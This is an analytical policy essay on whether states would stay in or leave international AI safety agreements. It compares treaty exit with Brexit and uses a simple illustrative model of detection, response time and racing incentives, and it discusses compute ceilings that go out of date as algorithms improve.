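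An article on Lawfare, a national security law website, is sceptical of international AI agreements. It argues that governments now pursue AI as they pursued technological superiority in the Cold War, and that a badly designed limit on American AI could undermine the peace and prosperity it was meant to protect. If American leaders hold this view, the United States will either stay out of an agreement or be among the first to leave, and analogies such as Brexit will not help much.

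The trade comparison seems right for states that buy their chips and models from others, and the arms control comparison for the few that could build the most powerful AI themselves.

### When does racing pay?

British lawmakers had a reason to change data protection law if G > p × L, where G was the gain from the change, p the added risk of losing access to EU data and L the cost of losing it. A state that has left an AI agreement and is considering a race faces a different calculation in three respects. The gain could be enormous. The others have only a short time to respond before it becomes permanent, whereas the EU could take years to punish Britain and still impose most of the loss. And most of the harm from a dangerous race could fall on other countries, so the leaver has little reason to count it. The leaver races if

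(1 − r) × G > r × L + h

where

- G is its gain if nobody responds in time;
- r is the chance that others do respond in time;
- L is the loss they then impose;
- h is the leaver's own share of the expected harm from the race.

The harm counts whether or not the others respond, because they may respond by racing too.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, provides a way to estimate r. If inspectors or intelligence agencies discover a secret race at an average rate of m times a month, and the others have w months in which a response would still work, then

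r = 1 − e^(−m × w).

Gan's model describes members that cheat, but its formula also applies to a state that has left and claims it still follows the old limits. The numbers below are invented and use m = 0.1, which means one discovery every ten months on average.

| | Middle power | Leading AI state |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if nobody responds in time (G) | 5 | 200 |
| Months in which to respond (w) | 24 | 4 |
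| Chance of a response in time (r) | 91% | 33% |
| Loss the others impose (L) | 20 | 50 |
| Own share of the expected harm (h) | 1 of 20 | 50 of 200 |
| Left side: (1 − r) × G | 0.5 | 134.1 |
| Right side: r × L + h | 19.2 | 66.5 |
| Result | stays within the limits | races |

The middle power's result is robust, since it would stay within the limits unless the chance of a response fell below 16%. The leading state would not race if it counted all 200 units of harm instead of only its own 50, because the right side would rise to 216.5. Better detection could also stop it from racing, but r would have to reach 60%. With four months to respond, that would require a discovery every 4.4 months on average instead of every ten.

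Gan's own results are more hopeful at first. In the main example, two countries pause AI development, with one of them six months behind. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it breaks out alone and nobody responds, and 1.0 if both race. A 32% chance of discovery is then enough to remove the temptation, because

0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5.

But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. It needs 12 months if it begins at the start of the pause, 8.6 if it begins after a year, and 5.7 after two. After about 19 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to either side. Halving the price of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months. If the country that is behind has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months at the start, and the agreement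 cannot work without cheaper monitoring. The payoffs are illustrative, so the dates are not forecasts. The finding that response time shrinks is more reliable, because it holds in every variant in which the countries have any time to respond.

### A middle power leaves and keeps its law

Imagine a country with good universities, several large data centres and no chip factory. Its law bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires a licence for those between 10^22 and 10^24, the thresholds in Scher and colleagues' draft. It leaves the agreement because it dislikes obeying a council on which it has no seat, and the exit terms let it keep its chips.

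If a state has written an AI safety agreement into domestic law, leaving the agreement changes nothing for its companies at first, because the law stays in force until the legislature repeals it. Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, cites a small precedent from Nauru. Its government ended a 1976 agreement that allowed appeals from its courts to Australia's highest court, and a legal scholar argued that the act implementing the agreement was still in force. Domestic law can also stop an exit. After South Africa gave notice that it would leave the International Criminal Court, a South African court ruled that the government needed parliament's approval, and in March 2017 the government cancelled the notice.

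The government would also have little reason to loosen the law. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that middle powers cannot match the United States or China in every part of the AI industry, and that depending on American or Chinese companies' AI exposes a country to decisions made elsewhere. The remaining members could use this dependence to punish the state that left.

So far this matches what happened in Britain. Problems begin when the members change their limit. Suppose better algorithms let developers get the same results with a tenth of the computing power, and the members lower their limit to 10^23. The leaver's limit is still 10^24, so its companies can legally run training ten times larger than any member allows, and foreign developers have a reason to move there. This is passive divergence, and nobody in the country has decided to race. Britain's failure to copy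 the EU's restrictions on 13 chemicals mostly put people in Britain at risk, whereas a dangerous AI model could harm people anywhere.

### A leading AI state leaves

If the United States or China left an AI safety agreement in order to race, laws inherited from the agreement might cause some delay. An American president can end a treaty without Congress, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but cannot repeal a statute. The president could still decline to enforce the statute.

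*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) addresses the worry that states will be too tempted to break an AI agreement. It argues that if members can check compliance almost in real time, a breach is worthwhile only if it achieves something decisive within hours. This argument works well for secret breaches but less well for exit, because a state that has lawfully left no longer has to let others monitor its chips.

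To deter a state from leaving, the other leading state would have to threaten to race as well or to stop the leaver by force, and both threats may be hard to believe. In Gan's model, a government races in response only if recovering its position is worth the added danger. If a race begun at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leading country would rather wait than race during the first six months, so its threat to race is not credible until safety research has made racing less dangerous.

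Plan A would place each country's data centres where the other could destroy them. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* questions whether either country would attack, because the attacker would lose its own data centres in return. If the United States broke the agreement and China retaliated, China's computing power would fall from about half of America's to about a tenth, since only chips stored from before the agreement would survive. China would attack only if it were convinced that the race was too dangerous to allow. A government could well be too frightened to race but not frightened enough to wreck its own economy, and the country that left would then face neither a race nor an attack.

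Waiting makes this worse if the number of chips keeps growing. Under Plan A, computing power grows a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while the countries hold back progress in software. Forethought relies on the planners' estimate that ten times the computing power makes a race to superintelligence about five times faster. A race that would have lasted a year would take

365 ÷ 5² ≈ 15 days in 2033,

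and less than a day in 2040. Gan assumes that extra computing power helps less, so a hundredfold increase speeds up research only tenfold and the 2033 race would take about five weeks. Either way, sanctions would not work in time. Forethought would rather stop adding chips and let software improve slowly, but admits that software leaks more easily to secret projects.

### Nobody leaves

Members could lose most of the agreement's protection even if every state stayed, complied exactly and never changed the ceiling of 10^24 operations. If developers needed half as much computing power each year for the same result, a training run at the ceiling would after two years match one of 4 × 10^24 today, roughly what Scher and colleagues estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. After ten years, it would match one of about 10^27.

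Scher and colleagues anticipate this in their draft, which bans research into better training algorithms and lets the technical body test new models and change the thresholds unless the Executive Council vetoes the change. The technical body does not have to wait for the review conferences, which meet every three years. In that time, the ceiling in this example would come to allow models equivalent to eight times the original limit.

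Plan A is less developed here. *AI 2040*, a critique of it, objects that the plan details how the two countries would watch and threaten each other's computing power but has no actual procedures for making decisions. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that as chips and algorithms improve, dangerous AI may eventually need only the hardware that a university owns, and then no inspection could reassure anyone. It concludes that the agreement does not need to last indefinitely because it should achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

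### Outdated rules or exit?

Most of the gap between British and EU rules has come from new EU laws that Britain did not copy. This passive divergence does not by itself show that an AI agreement is more likely to fail because its rules go out of date than because a member leaves.

The history of other treaties gives this reading some support. States rarely leave treaties, and old texts tend to stay unchanged. Scher and colleagues note that nobody has formally amended the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Outer Space Treaty. Members can also neglect an agreement without leaving it. Finke reports that by September 2025 only 57 of the 194 parties to the Paris Agreement had submitted the climate plans due that February.

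But agreements between a few military rivals have often failed mainly for reasons other than outdated rules. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. In 2019 it left the treaty banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles, citing Russian breaches. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026.

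Passive divergence is also a loose parallel for an AI agreement whose ceiling becomes outdated while every member stays in. EU rules moved ahead of Britain's because EU institutions keep updating them, but the AI ceiling falls behind the technology rather than another set of rules. The true parallel to Britain is a middle power that leaves the agreement and keeps its old ceiling.

Brexit does suggest that making rules easier to update can give states a reason to leave. The EU can change its law quickly in many fields because a majority of governments can outvote the rest, and the Leave campaign promised to reverse that loss of control. Daßler and colleagues found that organisations that decide by majority or weighted voting are more likely to have an exit clause, which fits their argument that states expecting to lose votes demand one as insurance. They also think Article 50 probably made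 Brexit easier.

Scher and colleagues' draft allows quick updates but penalizes exit heavily, since a state that leaves loses its chips. Finke's proposal is easier to leave, but its cap could lapse after five years unless the members agreed on conditions for loosening it or on an extension. For an agreement that depends on two states able to build superintelligence, exit is the greater danger. Among the many countries that buy their chips from others, the rules are more likely to fail by becoming outdated.
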